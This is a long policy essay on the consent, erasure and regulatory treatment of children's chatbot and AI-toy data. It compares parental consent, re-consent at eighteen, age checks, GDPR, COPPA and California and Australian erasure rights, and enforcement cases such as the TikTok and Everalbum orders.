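The first premise is true but proves less than it seems to. Everybody lives with decisions they made when they were younger, and a woman of thirty can't cancel a mortgage on the grounds that she signed it at twenty-five. A critic could add that the consequences are still speculative, since no employer or insurer is known to have rejected an adult over a childhood chat. The Character.AI sale is a partial answer. If the court approves it, then on the most natural reading of its terms, Theo's chats will go to a new owner a few weeks after his eighteenth birthday, whether or not anyone ever uses them against him.

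The second premise separates Nora from the woman with the mortgage, but it is very strong only for young children and weakens steadily through the teens. A nine-year-old can't agree to thirty years of storage, but a seventeen-year-old perhaps can, judging by the study of biobank consent. It would be strange for her agreement to become invalid when she turns eighteen a week later. Kasperbauer and Halverson give a reason for caution even about older teenagers, whose moral values are still changing and who may see the same facts differently at eighteen, although adults change their minds too.

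The third premise is too strict as it stands, though most people accept something like it, since parents hold power over children for the children's sake. *Leave them kids alone?* (Bagattini, 2025) quotes the philosopher Harry Brighouse's view that an adult deciding for a child should not follow "his or her own interests". But parents often make irreversible choices for reasons of their own, such as moving to another country for work, having a second child, or raising the first one in a religion. US research rules even let parents enrol a child in a study that can't benefit the child, provided the risk is minimal. Besides acting for the child's sake, a parent may accept a small risk to the child for the good of the family or other people.

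A parent's authority to make irreversible choices like those comes mostly from the need to make them early. A child has to live somewhere and go to some school, so somebody must choose before she can. But nobody has to decide when Nora is nine whether a company may hold her chats when she is thirty. Her father can permit storage for the school year, or until she turns eighteen, and let her decide about any storage after that.

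One objection to the fourth premise is that children benefit from services built on other children's data, such as speech recognition for those who can't type yet. If every family used such a system and none contributed to it, it would soon get worse, so it is reasonable to ask families to contribute. A parent could sensibly agree to let a company train a speech system on recordings without names, especially since one child's contribution adds little risk.

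That defence doesn't justify keeping Nora's named chats forever. The next child's chatbot doesn't need them once training is done, and keeping them longer only exposes Nora to the risk of a leak or a sale. The premise therefore holds for indefinite retention but not for some kinds of training. It is more convincing against training a companion app to hold a lonely child's attention than against training a toy to understand her.

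Nora's father could authorise the company to store her data during her childhood, but his authority ended when she became an adult. The company should then ask her whether it may keep the record, or delete it. US law already partly requires this for young children. The FTC gives the example of a learning app whose subscription a parent lets expire. The app's company can't keep the child's information, even if the parent never asks for its deletion, because the purpose the parent agreed to has ended.

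Consent that lapses later is almost useless for training, because the model has already learned from the data. The company should have trained on that data only if the parent had the authority to allow it at the time. This is a reason to settle whether the parent has that authority before training, and to ask for consent to training separately. The revised COPPA rule requires separate consent only when the data goes to a third party.

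### The right to an open future

The philosopher Joel Feinberg gave the best-known account of what parents owe the adults their children will become. He developed it in response to *Wisconsin v. Yoder*, the 1972 case in which the US Supreme Court let Amish parents take their children out of school after the eighth grade. According to *Pubertal Suppression for Transgender Youth*, Feinberg thought this severely limited the lives and careers the children could later choose.

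Feinberg called some of a child's rights "rights-in-trust". A five-year-old can't vote or choose a religion, but adults can violate her right to do so later by making it impossible before she grows up. He wrote that a child has a right to have future options "kept open until he is a fully formed self-determining adult" (quoted in *Puberty Suppression for Pediatric Gender Dysphoria*). *Is selecting better than modifying?* derives from this a practical rule that irreversible decisions should wait until the child is legally able to make them.

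Critics have found the idea hard to apply. *Genetic modification and genetic determinism* raises the questions of how anyone could compare two possible futures and say which is more open, and whether it is sometimes good to close off a choice. A child who practises the violin for three hours a day has less time to become a swimmer, and a parent who insisted on keeping both futures open might leave her good at neither. *The ethics of Wegovy* describes the philosopher Joseph Millum's objection that a person with more options isn't necessarily more autonomous. Adding a hundred trivial or repugnant choices, for example, doesn't make her more autonomous.

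These criticisms weigh most heavily against the demand that parents keep as many options open as possible. The argument about data requires much less of parents and doesn't depend on counting a child's possible futures. Nora loses one particular option, to decide who knows what she said about her family when she was nine, and her father gains little by giving it away for her.

A stronger objection is that old chats seldom prevent someone from choosing a way of life, as a lack of schooling can. Nora can still become a doctor while a company stores her chats. But a sale or leak can't be fully undone, because nobody can make strangers forget what they have read.

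Feinberg's idea also counts against deleting everything at eighteen, because deletion is irreversible and some adults will want their childhood messages. The company would leave the new adult the most options if it stopped using the record, offered her a copy, and deleted its own copy after a fixed period.

### Asking again at eighteen

Medical researchers faced this problem years before chatbot companies did. Biobanks hold samples that parents agreed to donate when their children were small, and the samples can remain useful for decades. Giesbertz, Bredenoord and van Delden (2016), in *When Children Become Adults*, set out four policies for when the children grow up. They object to the common word "re-consent" because the child never consented.

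A biobank can lose participants when it asks them to consent again as adults. *An Update From the Pediatric Proton Consortium Registry* (Hess, Indelicato and colleagues, 2018) reports that a US registry of children treated with proton radiation for tumours removed three patients who did not consent again at 18. How many participants a biobank loses depends on its policy. Suppose 100 donors have just turned 18 and, if asked, 25 would agree to stay in, 5 would decline and 70 would not reply. The last column shows the result of each policy for these hypothetical donors.

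| Policy | What happens at adulthood | Records kept, of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Thin opt-out | Nobody contacts the donor, who can still withdraw | 100, unless someone withdraws unprompted |
| Thick opt-out | The biobank contacts the donor and keeps the sample unless the donor withdraws | 95 |
| Best-effort opt-in | The biobank asks for consent but keeps the sample if there is no reply | 95 |
| Strict opt-in | The biobank asks for consent and destroys the sample if there is no reply | 25 |

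The result depends almost entirely on how the biobank treats donors who don't reply. If most don't, a strict opt-in rule could ruin a study of a childhood treatment's long-term effects, even though few donors object.

Giesbertz and colleagues recommend the thick opt-out as the usual rule, provided the biobank makes a real effort to inform people. European regulators treat a parent's consent under the GDPR in essentially the same way. But the researchers think strict opt-in may suit cases with higher risks or commercial interests. A chatbot company has a commercial interest in a record that may include the child's name and describe her fears, so by their reasoning it should have to meet the stricter standard.

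The main argument against asking for consent again, that people are hard to find, is also weaker for a chatbot company. Biobanks often lose touch with donors, and US regulators dropped a 2015 proposal to require fresh consent, partly because finding everyone would have been so hard. Review boards can still waive consent when a study involves minimal risk and couldn't practicably go ahead otherwise. A chatbot company can ask its users the next time they log in. Most of those it can't reach have stopped using the service and get no benefit from their old accounts.

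In medicine, many people seem comfortable relying on old consent. Kasperbauer and Halverson cite a survey of 1,186 US adults in which 54 percent opposed asking donors for consent again, and only 26 percent objected to continued use when the biobank couldn't reach the donor. Younger people are somewhat keener on being asked. In a survey of 211 adolescents in British Columbia, 55 percent called being asked again important or very important, though 54 percent would still let the biobank keep using samples if it couldn't reach the donor. Both surveys were about research into disease. Respondents might be less willing to let a company keep their conversations to improve a product, but nobody seems to have surveyed them about that.

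Asking also matters because people forget. Most of the 30 Australian adults in another survey did not remember donating to a cancer biobank as minors, yet 18 of them supported being asked again. Newer projects plan from the start to ask again. *Views of children and young adults about Whole Genome Sequencing* (Parfett, Johnson and colleagues, 2024) describes a British project in which parents consent to the sequencing of a newborn's whole genome, and the project will ask the child at 16 about continued storage. An AI toy company could make the same promise in its first notice to parents.

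### Contracts, photographs and family videos

Contract law has long let people cancel agreements they made as minors. In most US states, someone who makes a contract before turning 18 can cancel it until then or within a reasonable time afterwards, with exceptions for necessities such as food. A seventeen-year-old who accepts a chatbot's terms of service could use this rule to escape them. After a contract is cancelled, each side normally gives back what it can, but a company can't give back what it has learned from her chats.

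The rule that minors can cancel their contracts may be little help in practice. Four high school students sued the maker of Turnitin, which checks essays for plagiarism and stores them to compare with later ones. In 2008 a federal court in Virginia refused to let the students cancel their agreement with the company because they had kept its benefits, which included having their work graded. That reasoning seems harsh, since their schools had required them to use Turnitin. An appeals court upheld the result in 2009 on copyright grounds, without relying on the contract.

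A parent's consent can be harder to undo than a child's. In 1975 the mother of the ten-year-old actor Brooke Shields signed consents that gave a photographer unlimited use of nude photographs of her daughter. When Shields later tried to stop their use, New York's highest court ruled against her in 1983 by four votes to three. It held that because a state statute let parents give such consent, the ordinary power to cancel it did not apply.

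COPPA also lets parents consent for their children, so a company might make the same argument about a child's chats. The comparison is far from exact, because COPPA was meant to restrict companies, and a parent's consent only lets them collect data within the act's other limits. Still, the case shows that a court may hold an adult to her mother's consent even when the harm to her is obvious.

Some state legislatures, by contrast, have recently given people a way to remove content their parents filmed of them as children for online audiences. Since July 2025, a Minnesota law has let anyone aged 13 or older, including adults, demand the deletion of content that features them as minors. A 2025 Utah law also gives adults a way to have such videos removed. Lawmakers had heard from grown children of families who made popular videos, including Shari Franke, whose mother drew a large YouTube audience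 with videos of the family before going to prison for child abuse.

Under these laws, a parent's permission doesn't settle the matter for life. They are a better model for chats than contract law because they deal with the material itself, and the adult doesn't need to prove that any agreement was unfair. But they place the duty on whoever controls the account, usually a parent, and they rely on the adult to ask, as does the GDPR's right to erasure (Article 17). A woman whose childhood is on YouTube knows it is there, but Theo may have forgotten about his "therapist" character, so a law for chats would have to make the company contact him.

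### Checking who is a child

Every rule about children's consent requires a company to know which of its users are children, and finding out usually means collecting more data. Suppose a chatbot has a million users and 5 percent of them are under 13. To find those 50,000 children by scanning faces, the company would also have to scan the other 950,000 users. It would then hold pictures of everyone, including children whose parents had not yet agreed.

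Data collected for age checks can leak. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that a breach at an outside company might have exposed images of about 70,000 users' identity documents. Some users had sent these in to appeal decisions about their age. A passport photograph can identify a person for years, so a badly run age check may create a more dangerous record than the chats it was meant to protect.

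Asking for a birthdate requires much less data, but children can easily lie. During the 2025 revision of the COPPA rule, an industry commenter asked the Federal Trade Commission to let companies estimate visitors' ages from photographs without a parent's consent. The agency replied that it had not proposed such an exception. A company therefore risked breaking the law if it collected a child's photograph without that consent, even to check the child's age more reliably than by asking.

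On February 25, 2026, the FTC removed most of that risk. Under its *COPPA* enforcement policy statement, the agency will not sue a company for collecting a child's information without a parent's consent if the company uses the information only to determine age. The company must delete the information promptly, keep it secure, describe the practice in its privacy policy and use a method of determining age that is likely to be reasonably accurate. It may share the information only with outside firms that have promised in writing to protect it, use it for nothing else and delete it. The company must also comply with the rest of the COPPA rule.

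The policy applies to general-audience services and to services that attract children without mainly targeting them. A company that makes a toy for six-year-olds does not benefit from it, because it has to treat every user as a child.

This is a reasonable trade if companies keep to the conditions. A face scan deleted within a minute harms a nine-year-old much less than years of chats that a company collected because it believed she was nineteen. But parents can't see whether the company deleted the scan. The statement also binds only the FTC. States can enforce COPPA too, according to the agency's guide, so a state attorney general could still sue over a scan that the FTC had decided to overlook.

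A company also has a reason not to check users' ages. If a check shows that a user is eleven, the company has the "actual knowledge" that triggers COPPA and must get her parent's consent or delete her information. The FTC's policy makes checking legally safer, but it doesn't make ignorance less profitable. State laws that require age checks do more to change this, though they also make adults prove their age.

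Some age checks expose less data about the child. Greenberg Traurig's *FTC Signals Relaxed COPPA Enforcement for Age-Verification Technologies* lists reusable tokens among the technologies the FTC discussed at a workshop in January 2026. An outside service checks a person's age once and issues a token, which could show each website only that the user is under 13 or over 18. The FTC had already said in its 2025 commentary that information about a child's age from a reliable third party doesn't count as personal information collected from the child. A chatbot company could therefore accept such tokens without relying on the new policy, though someone still has to do the original check.

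However a company checks a user's age, it should delete the evidence, such as a scan, and keep only the date she turns eighteen from the check. Without a record of her age, nobody could later separate the chats she had at eleven from those she had as an adult. The company could also use the date to know when to ask her whether it may keep her childhood chats.

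## The adult's right to have childhood records erased

If the company never asks Nora whether it may keep her childhood chats, she has to ask it to delete them. Erasure means deleting stored data at the request of the person it concerns. Companies sometimes hide a chat instead, so that Nora can't see it but their staff still can, or de-identify it and keep the text. The separate right to correction would let Nora have an outdated label such as "falling behind in mathematics" changed, but not remove something true that she had said about her mother.

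In 2025, data protection authorities across Europe asked organisations how they handle erasure requests. The European Data Protection Board published the results in *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026). Some organisations let people close an account but kept the data in their internal systems, and seemed to think they had erased it. Others only masked part of the data or replaced names with codes.

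### The European right

Article 17 of the GDPR gives people a right to erasure on any of six grounds. These include cases where the company no longer needs the data, where it processed the data unlawfully, where the person has successfully objected to the processing, and where the person has withdrawn consent and the company has no other legal ground. The sixth, Article 17(1)(f), covers data that a company collected while offering an online service directly to a child.

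Recital 65 states that the right to erasure is particularly relevant when someone consented as a child without fully understanding the risks. The person can use the right "notwithstanding the fact that he or she is no longer a child". A recital only guides how courts read the articles, but Article 17 sets no age limit, so a company would find it very hard to argue that the right ends at 18.

The EDPB describes the ground for erasing children's data, Article 17(1)(f), as covering data collected from a minor on the basis of consent. If Nora's chatbot company relied on its legitimate interest instead, it could argue that this ground never applied. Nora could still object to the processing, and the company would then have to show compelling reasons to continue. Her easiest argument is probably that the company no longer needs questions about fractions that she asked sixteen years ago, when she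 was nine. If the company did rely on consent, Article 17(1)(f) helps her because, unlike the ground for withdrawn consent, it applies even if the company has another legal basis for keeping the data.

A company can refuse erasure to the extent that it needs the data for one of five reasons: freedom of expression and information, a legal duty or public task, public health, archiving and research, or legal claims. More than a dozen authorities told the EDPB of difficulties with these exceptions, and some organisations applied them without looking at the particular request.

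### The parent's right under COPPA

Under COPPA, the right to have a child's data deleted belongs to the parent. The rule lets "a parent whose child has provided personal information" direct the company to delete it "at any time". But it defines a child as someone under 13, and it has no provision for what happens to the parent's right once the child turns 13. Nora's father could argue that "at any time" includes the year she turns 25. The company could reply that Nora is no longer a child under the rule.

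Nora has no deletion right under COPPA on either reading. If her father's right survived, only he could demand the deletion of her childhood chats, and she would have no one to ask if he had died or they no longer spoke. Senator Hassan therefore had good reason to ask Bondu whether adults who had used its toy as children could have their data deleted. A toy company can agree to do this, but COPPA doesn't let the adult require it.

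The company must still delete children's data that it no longer reasonably needs. Nora cannot sue under COPPA herself, but she could report a violation to the Federal Trade Commission or her state's attorney general, who would decide whether to act. In 2022 a federal appeals court allowed families to sue Google and several YouTube channels under state law over conduct that COPPA also prohibits. Nora might be too late for such a lawsuit. States often pause the deadline for suing until a person turns 18, but she would then usually have only a few years to sue unless she had no way to discover the problem earlier.

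### California and other states

The California Consumer Privacy Act gives Nora a much better claim, if she lives in California and the company is large enough to be covered. She can ask a business to delete personal information it collected from her, regardless of her age now or when she typed it. The business must normally answer within 45 days, or 90 if it explains the delay. There are exceptions for security, legal duties, free speech and some research. Another exception, for internal uses that fit what the consumer would expect, is vague enough to cause disputes. A company might claim that users expect it to improve its chatbot with old chats, but a woman who closed her account as a child is unlikely to expect that.

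The words "from her" limit the right. It covers the chats because Nora typed them, but the company produced the label "prone to anxiety" itself, so it could delete every chat and argue that it may keep the label. Among other states, Virginia extends the deletion right to data a company has "obtained about" a person, while Utah covers only data the person provided.

California also has a deletion system for data brokers, companies that sell information about people with whom they have no direct relationship. Since January 2026, residents have been able to send one request to all registered brokers through a state website called DROP. Since August, brokers have had to check it at least every 45 days and delete the data of any requester they can match to their records. A broker that ignores a request risks a fine of $200 a day. The system doesn't cover the chatbot company's own records, because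 Nora dealt with that company directly. A broker could also fail to match her to a childhood record filed under her father's email address.

Laws written for teenagers give adults only limited help. A California law in force since 2015 lets minors remove what they have posted online, but it covers only posts other people can see, not private chats. A website can also comply by hiding a post while keeping it on its servers. Connecticut lets minors have their social media accounts taken down and deleted. Both states limit these rights to people who are still minors. New York's Child Data Protection Act is more promising for teenagers who have just turned 18, because it appears to require a company that learns of the birthday to get their informed consent before processing the old data any further. However, only the state's attorney general can enforce the act.

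### Australia's draft code

A draft Australian code would give children a strong right to have their data destroyed, but they would lose that right when they become adults. The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), the country's privacy regulator, published the draft *Privacy (Children's Online Privacy) Code 2026* in March. A child could ask an online service to destroy specified information about them, as could a parent if the child is under 15 or lacks the capacity to ask. The service would have to respond within 30 days, or 60 for complex requests. It could refuse for reasons such as a serious threat to someone's safety, legal proceedings between it and the child, or the needs of law enforcement.

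Under the draft, de-identifying the data would not be enough. The regulator explains in its *Draft Explanatory Statement Exposure Draft Children's Online Privacy Code* that organisations sometimes de-identify data badly and that others can combine datasets to work out whose it is. It also cites a July 2025 YouGov poll, organised by the campaign group Reset.Tech Australia, in which 92 percent of 1,624 Australians aged 13 to 17 supported a right to erasure.

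*Children's Online Privacy Code*, a submission by the Law Council of Australia, which represents the country's lawyers, points out that the draft code would give the right only to people who ask before they turn 18. The Law Council wants to extend it to adults of any age, because the data may last indefinitely and people understand the risks better as adults. That is a good argument, and the draft gives no reason for stopping at 18. The Law Council also notes that the draft seems to let only the person who gave consent withdraw it, so a child might be unable to withdraw consent given by a parent.

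Others think the right is already too broad. The law firm Allens, in its commentary *Draft Children's Online Privacy Code* (2026), objects that the draft has no allowance for "reasonable steps" and could let a child demand the destruction of information that belongs to someone else. The Law Council shares some of these concerns and would allow an exception where destruction is technically impossible or would take disproportionate effort, because deleting data from backups and shared systems can be difficult. But it also wants the code to make companies notify third parties that received the child's data, which the draft does not do.

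The OAIC has committed to registering the final code by December 10, 2026, so these details could still change. A separate bill could fill the gap for adults. According to Information Age's *Australians to gain 'right to erasure' under privacy reforms* (2026), the government released draft legislation in August that would let people of any age ask large platforms, including AI services, to delete their data. The attorney-general hoped to pass it within a year. It would cover platforms with annual revenue above $500 million or more than 2.5 million average monthly users. ChatGPT would easily qualify, but the maker of a talking toy probably would not, even though its records may be more intimate.

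### Nora's request at 25

Suppose Nora is now 25 and the laws have not changed. She wants the homework chatbot company to erase what she typed at nine. She has no account, and the only email address on file was her father's. We can compare what happens if she has always lived in Berlin with what happens if she has always lived in Los Angeles.

An adult who wants her childhood records erased should begin by asking for a copy. The European Data Protection Board lists it as good practice to let people see their data before they decide whether to erase it. A copy would show her whether there is anything she wants to keep. She can also ask who else received the data. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that companies must normally name the specific recipients if asked. California allows companies to list only the categories of business that bought the data.

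The hardest step for Nora is proving that the chats are hers. Her passport proves who she is, but the company may have nothing to compare it with if the account contained only a nickname and her father's email address. In Berlin, the company can ask for more information if it reasonably doubts her identity. It can refuse her request if it shows that it can't tell which data is hers, but she may then offer more details. In California, a company normally verifies a person without an account by matching two or three pieces of information against its records. For sensitive data, it may also require a declaration signed under penalty of perjury.

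Nora could give her father's old email address, her birthdate, the name of her school and the months when she used the chatbot. She could also mention something few people would know, such as having written about her mother's chemo. The simplest proof would be her father's confirmation of the request from the old address, if he is alive, willing and still able to log in.

A company should demand stronger proof of identity before sending out a copy of childhood chats than before deleting them. An impostor who receives the copy can read what Nora said about her family when she was nine. If the company deletes the chats at an impostor's request, Nora loses a record she may not have known about, which is a real loss but usually a smaller one.

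In Berlin, once the company accepts that the chats are hers, it has one month to respond, or three if the request is complex. California's limits are 45 and 90 days. The outcome also depends on what she wants erased.

| What she wants erased | Berlin (GDPR) | Los Angeles (California law) | COPPA alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chats | Yes, unless an exception applies | Yes, unless an exception applies | No right of her own |
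| Inferred profile | Yes, on the same terms | Doubtful, because the company did not collect it from her | No right of her own |
| Copies sold to others | The company must tell recipients about the erasure, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort | The company must tell buyers to delete, with a similar exception; DROP covers registered brokers | No right of her own |
| Trained model | Only if it contains personal data about her | Only if it contains personal information about her | No right of her own |

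Living in Berlin helps Nora most with the inferred profile. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on a candidate's exam paper were the candidate's personal data. A label such as "prone to anxiety" is much the same kind of comment about her, so she can ask the company to erase it along with the chats.

Erasing data from a trained model is much harder in both the EU and California. Under the European Data Protection Board's 2024 opinion, the GDPR applies to a model only if someone could realistically extract personal data from it. California amended its law in 2024 to clarify that personal information can exist in AI systems capable of outputting it. Nora would have to show that the model can output something about her, and if she typed the sentence only once, it probably can't. Even if it could, the company would have to find a way to remove her data from the weights.

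If the company refuses, Nora can complain to the data protection authority in Berlin or go to court. In California she can complain to the state's privacy agency or attorney general, but the privacy act lets individuals sue only over certain data breaches, not over a refused deletion.

### How often companies comply

No published figures seem to show how often adults ask for childhood records to be erased, or how often they succeed. The best evidence on erasure in general is the EDPB review, which collected answers from 764 organisations, about 42 percent of which processed children's data. Most of the organisations had received no erasure requests in the previous two years. Organisations tended to reject either very few requests or more than half. The authorities that carried out enforcement investigations found the refusals generally justified, and nearly two thirds of all the authorities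 rated compliance as "average".

We can learn little about chatbot companies from these figures. More than half of the organisations were public bodies, which often have a legal duty to keep records. Fewer than one in ten of the 7,943 organisations the authorities contacted responded, and the EDPB thinks some may have stayed silent for fear of an investigation. Those with the worst practices were perhaps the least likely to reply. Seven authorities observed that children and other vulnerable people, or their parents and guardians, made more than their share of the requests.

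Researchers at the University of California, Irvine, asked more than 500 registered data brokers what they held about a person, and about 40 percent never replied. These were requests to see data rather than delete it, but a broker that ignores one kind of request will probably ignore the other. Testers could check a chatbot company in a similar way by holding invented conversations, asking the company to delete them a year later, and then requesting a copy of whatever remained. This would catch a company that had only hidden the chats, provided it answered the second request honestly.

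### Reasons to keep a childhood record

Free expression is a serious reason to refuse erasure when other people have published or discussed what a child said. A newspaper should not have to delete an accurate report about a teenage activist because she later regrets her views. US data companies also cite a 2011 Supreme Court decision that treated information as a form of speech and struck down Vermont's restrictions on selling doctors' prescribing records. But nobody has published Nora's chats, so deleting them at her request would take nothing from public debate. Her claim would be weaker if she had posted a story she wrote with a chatbot and other users had built on it.

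For researchers, bias is a stronger objection to erasure than the loss of one person's data, because the people who ask for erasure may differ from those who don't. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 children told a chatbot about an eating disorder, and half of them later have their chats erased, compared with 2 percent of the other 950. The remaining records would include 25 children with an eating disorder out of 956, or 2.6 percent, so a researcher would underestimate the problem by almost half. The GDPR's research exception can cover cases like this, but only if erasure would make the research impossible or seriously impair it. A company that only hopes somebody will study its chats shouldn't be able to use the exception.

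The most difficult objection is that erasure can destroy evidence of abuse. A child may have told a chatbot what a relative was doing to her and, as an adult, never want to see those messages again. But the messages might help convict the relative or protect a younger cousin. The exceptions to erasure for legal claims and safety preserve this evidence only if the company knows that the chat matters. The company could offer her a sealed copy before deleting its own. She could then change her mind at forty, and the messages wouldn't stay with a company that might be sold.

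A parent's right to delete creates a worse problem, because the parent may be the abuser. Under COPPA, a father could ask the company to delete the chats in which his daughter described what he did to her, and the rule lists no exception for evidence. The OAIC draft lets a service refuse if it reasonably believes that destroying the information would seriously threaten someone's safety, or that law enforcement needs it. COPPA should have a similar exception, though the company would need to check for signs of abuse before carrying out a parent's request.

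## What regulators have ordered: fines, deleted data and destroyed models

Nora's erasure request covers only her own chats, but a regulator can act for every child who used a service, including those who have forgotten it. It can fine the company, order it to delete stored data, or order it to delete models built with unlawfully obtained data. Lawyers call an order to delete models a model destruction order, or algorithmic disgorgement.

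In the main cases on children's data, regulators have used fines, data deletion and model destruction in different ways. Most of the American cases ended in settlements, so no court decided whether the allegations in them were true.

| Case | Year | Data | Age group | Penalty | Data deleted | Models deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musical.ly, now TikTok (US) | 2019 | Account details, videos | Under 13 | $5.7 million | Yes, unless a parent consented | No |
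| Everalbum (US) | 2021 | Photos, face data | All ages | None | Yes | Yes |
| WW/Kurbo (US) | 2022 | Weight, food, contact details | Under 13 | $1.5 million | Yes, unless a parent consented | Yes |
| Instagram (Ireland) | 2022 | Contact details, public posts | 13 to 17 | €405 million | No | No |
| Edmodo (US) | 2023 | School accounts, advertising data | Under 13 | $6 million, suspended | On a schedule | Yes |
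| Alexa (US) | 2023 | Voice recordings, location | Mostly under 13 | $25 million | Inactive child profiles | No |
| TikTok (Ireland) | 2023 | Public accounts and posts | Under 18 | €345 million | No | No |
| OpenAI (Italy) | 2024 | Chats, training data | All ages | €15 million, annulled in 2026 | No | No |
| Replika (Italy) | 2025 | Companion chats | All ages | €5 million | No | No |
| Apitor (US) | 2025 | Location | Under 13 | $500,000, suspended | Yes, unless a parent consented | No |
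| Disney (US) | 2025 | Viewing data | Under 13 | $10 million | None announced | None announced |
| TikTok (US) | 2026 | Account details | Under 13 | $300 million, plus $100 million if the 2019 order ends | None announced | None announced |
| Meta (US states) | 2026 | Account details, among other issues | Under 13 for the COPPA claims | About $18 billion | Not among the main terms | Not among the main terms |

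Only three of the thirteen cases led to an order to delete models, and the Federal Trade Commission issued all three orders between 2021 and 2023.

### Fines and what they leave in place

A fine alone does not require a company to delete the data it holds. In September 2025 Disney agreed to pay $10 million because it had failed to label some of its YouTube videos as made for children, which let YouTube collect young viewers' data for targeted advertising. Disney also had to set up a programme for labelling its videos correctly, but the announced terms did not require anyone to delete the data YouTube had already collected.

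Apitor, which sells robot kits for children, is closer to the AI toy companies. The FTC alleged that its Android app included a Chinese company's software, which collected children's precise location without their parents' consent. The agency suspended the $500,000 penalty because Apitor couldn't pay it, so the children benefited only from the order's other terms, including deletion. A toy startup with a few employees could easily hold thousands of intimate transcripts and have no money for a fine, and a deletion order would then do much more for the children than a penalty the company can't pay.

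The case against Edmodo, a platform for schools, also ended with a suspended penalty. According to the government's complaint, Edmodo used pupils' data for advertising and relied on teachers to get the parental consent that the company was responsible for getting. In March 2020 it held data from about 36 million student accounts, with only about a million in use. The 2023 order required Edmodo to set a schedule for deleting data and to delete any models it had developed with children's data collected without authorisation from parents or schools. By then Edmodo had closed its American service, and nobody has said publicly whether it had any such models.

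### TikTok's $400 million settlement

Musical.ly was a video app that TikTok's owner, ByteDance, bought in 2017 and merged into TikTok the following year. In 2019 the government accused Musical.ly of collecting data from children under 13 without parental consent, failing to delete the data when parents asked, and keeping it too long. The resulting court order required the company to take down every video made by a user under 13, and either destroy the data it had improperly collected or get a parent's consent to keep it (Constantin, 2026, *A judge won't lift the order TikTok priced at $100m*).

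The government sued TikTok again in 2024. *TikTok settles children's privacy suit with DOJ for $400 million* (Ortutay, 2026) recounts its allegations that TikTok had ignored parents' requests to delete accounts and had left accounts open when it knew they belonged to children under 13. Parents who asked for deletion sometimes had to fill in a second form that duplicated the first. The FTC quoted a TikTok executive who allegedly warned that if a parent didn't fill in the second form, "we have actual knowledge of underage user[s] and took no action!"

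On August 21, 2026, TikTok settled the case for $400 million without admitting wrongdoing, according to Axios' *Scoop*. Of this, $300 million was due immediately, and the other $100 million is due only if a court ends the 2019 order. The US Department of Justice's announcement, *Justice Department Secures $400M Settlement with TikTok and ByteDance* (2026), mentions no duty to delete anything. DW (2026) also noted that the department specified no action against TikTok beyond the payment. So the lawsuit, which was partly about undeleted children's data, appears to have ended without a new order to delete it.

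The department credited TikTok with improving its practices since 2024. PPC Land's *TikTok pays $400 million* (2026) reports that a TikTok employee described the changes in a sworn declaration. TikTok now asks every new user for a date of birth and uses AI to scan captions, profiles and direct messages for signs that a user is under 13. It "systematically bans and deletes the data of tens of thousands" of suspected accounts. If that is accurate, TikTok may be deleting a lot of children's data anyway. But the declaration did not include the number of children the system misses or teenagers it wrongly bans.

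Ending the 2019 order would make such statements harder to check. The order requires sworn compliance reports and record-keeping until 2029, and lets the government interview employees who consent. If TikTok breaks the order, a judge can hold it in contempt, whereas a breach of COPPA alone would require a new lawsuit. The government argued that TikTok's American business now belongs to a new company with majority American ownership, which must obey COPPA with or without the order. COPPA does apply either way, but the order exists because the earlier owner had allegedly violated COPPA, and the 2024 lawsuit alleged that the owner then violated the order too.

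Constantin reads the $100 million as either the government's bonus for releasing TikTok from oversight or the price TikTok would pay for that release. ComplexDiscovery cautions that this is an interpretation, because nothing in the public papers shows what the parties meant the money to cover.

Shepardson (2026), in *US judge signals rejection of part of TikTok privacy settlement*, reports that Judge George Wu tentatively refused the government's request to end the order because, without more detail, he could not tell whether the settlement was "a durable remedy". Law360's *'So What?': Judge Pans DOJ Bid To End TikTok Consent Decree* reports that he said at a hearing on September 21 that he would not end the order just because the Justice Department had asked. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects FTC-TikTok Settlement Over Children's Privacy* (2026) reports that he rejected the whole $400 million deal,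 but the other two accounts describe only a refusal to end the order. By those two accounts, the $300 million payment stands and the government can keep checking on TikTok until 2029.

### Meta's settlement with the states

Meta's settlement the same month involves far more money, though only part of it concerns data. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) reports that Meta will pay up to $17.1 billion to 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, and more than $1 billion to Texas. The states had accused Meta of encouraging excessive use by children and teenagers, misleading the public about the risks, and breaking COPPA. The company disputed the claims.

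The states alleged under COPPA that Meta had collected, kept and used the data of children under 13. In the *Joint Motion to Enter Consent Judgment* (Oregon Department of Justice, 2026), Meta and 29 of the states asked the judge to approve the deal. They listed its main terms as daily time limits, night-time blocks, stronger age checks, tools for parents, and payments to the states, but did not list deletion. In *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026), the privacy group EPIC called for more action on Meta's "abusive underlying data practices".

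The settlement lets Meta use some children's data to build a model that detects users under 13. ComplexDiscovery's *The Meta Settlement Built an Age Assurance Architecture* explains that Meta undertook to develop this model and that the states gave up certain COPPA claims over the data it needs. Meta may generally hold data for age checks only long enough to establish a user's age, with exceptions for some specified data. Letting Meta use children's data this way is defensible, since software can't learn to recognise ten-year-olds without examples of them. But it differs sharply from the FTC's orders of 2021 to 2023, which required companies to destroy what they had built from such data.

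### Everalbum's face recognition models

The Everalbum order set the pattern for the Kurbo order a year later, though it was not specifically about children. Everalbum ran Ever, an app for storing photos and videos. According to the Federal Register's *Everalbum, Inc.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2021), the company added a feature in 2017 that grouped pictures by the faces in them. For most users, face recognition was on by default and they could not turn it off until April 2019, even though a help page said it was off unless the user turned it on.

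Everalbum also used faces from its users' photos to develop face recognition technology, some of which it sold to businesses under the name Paravision. It told people who closed their accounts that it would permanently delete their photos, but the FTC alleged that it deleted none until at least October 2019. A family that closed its account in 2018 could therefore have left years of a child's photos with a face recognition company.

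The final order, issued in May 2021, gave Everalbum 30 days to delete the photos and videos of users who had asked to close their accounts. It had 90 days to delete the numerical descriptions of faces it had made without users' express consent, along with any "Affected Work Product", which meant models and algorithms it had developed "in whole or in part" with users' images. Everalbum had to confirm each deletion under penalty of perjury. It could keep material it was otherwise legally required to preserve, such as evidence for a lawsuit, but it had to tell the agency what it was keeping and why.

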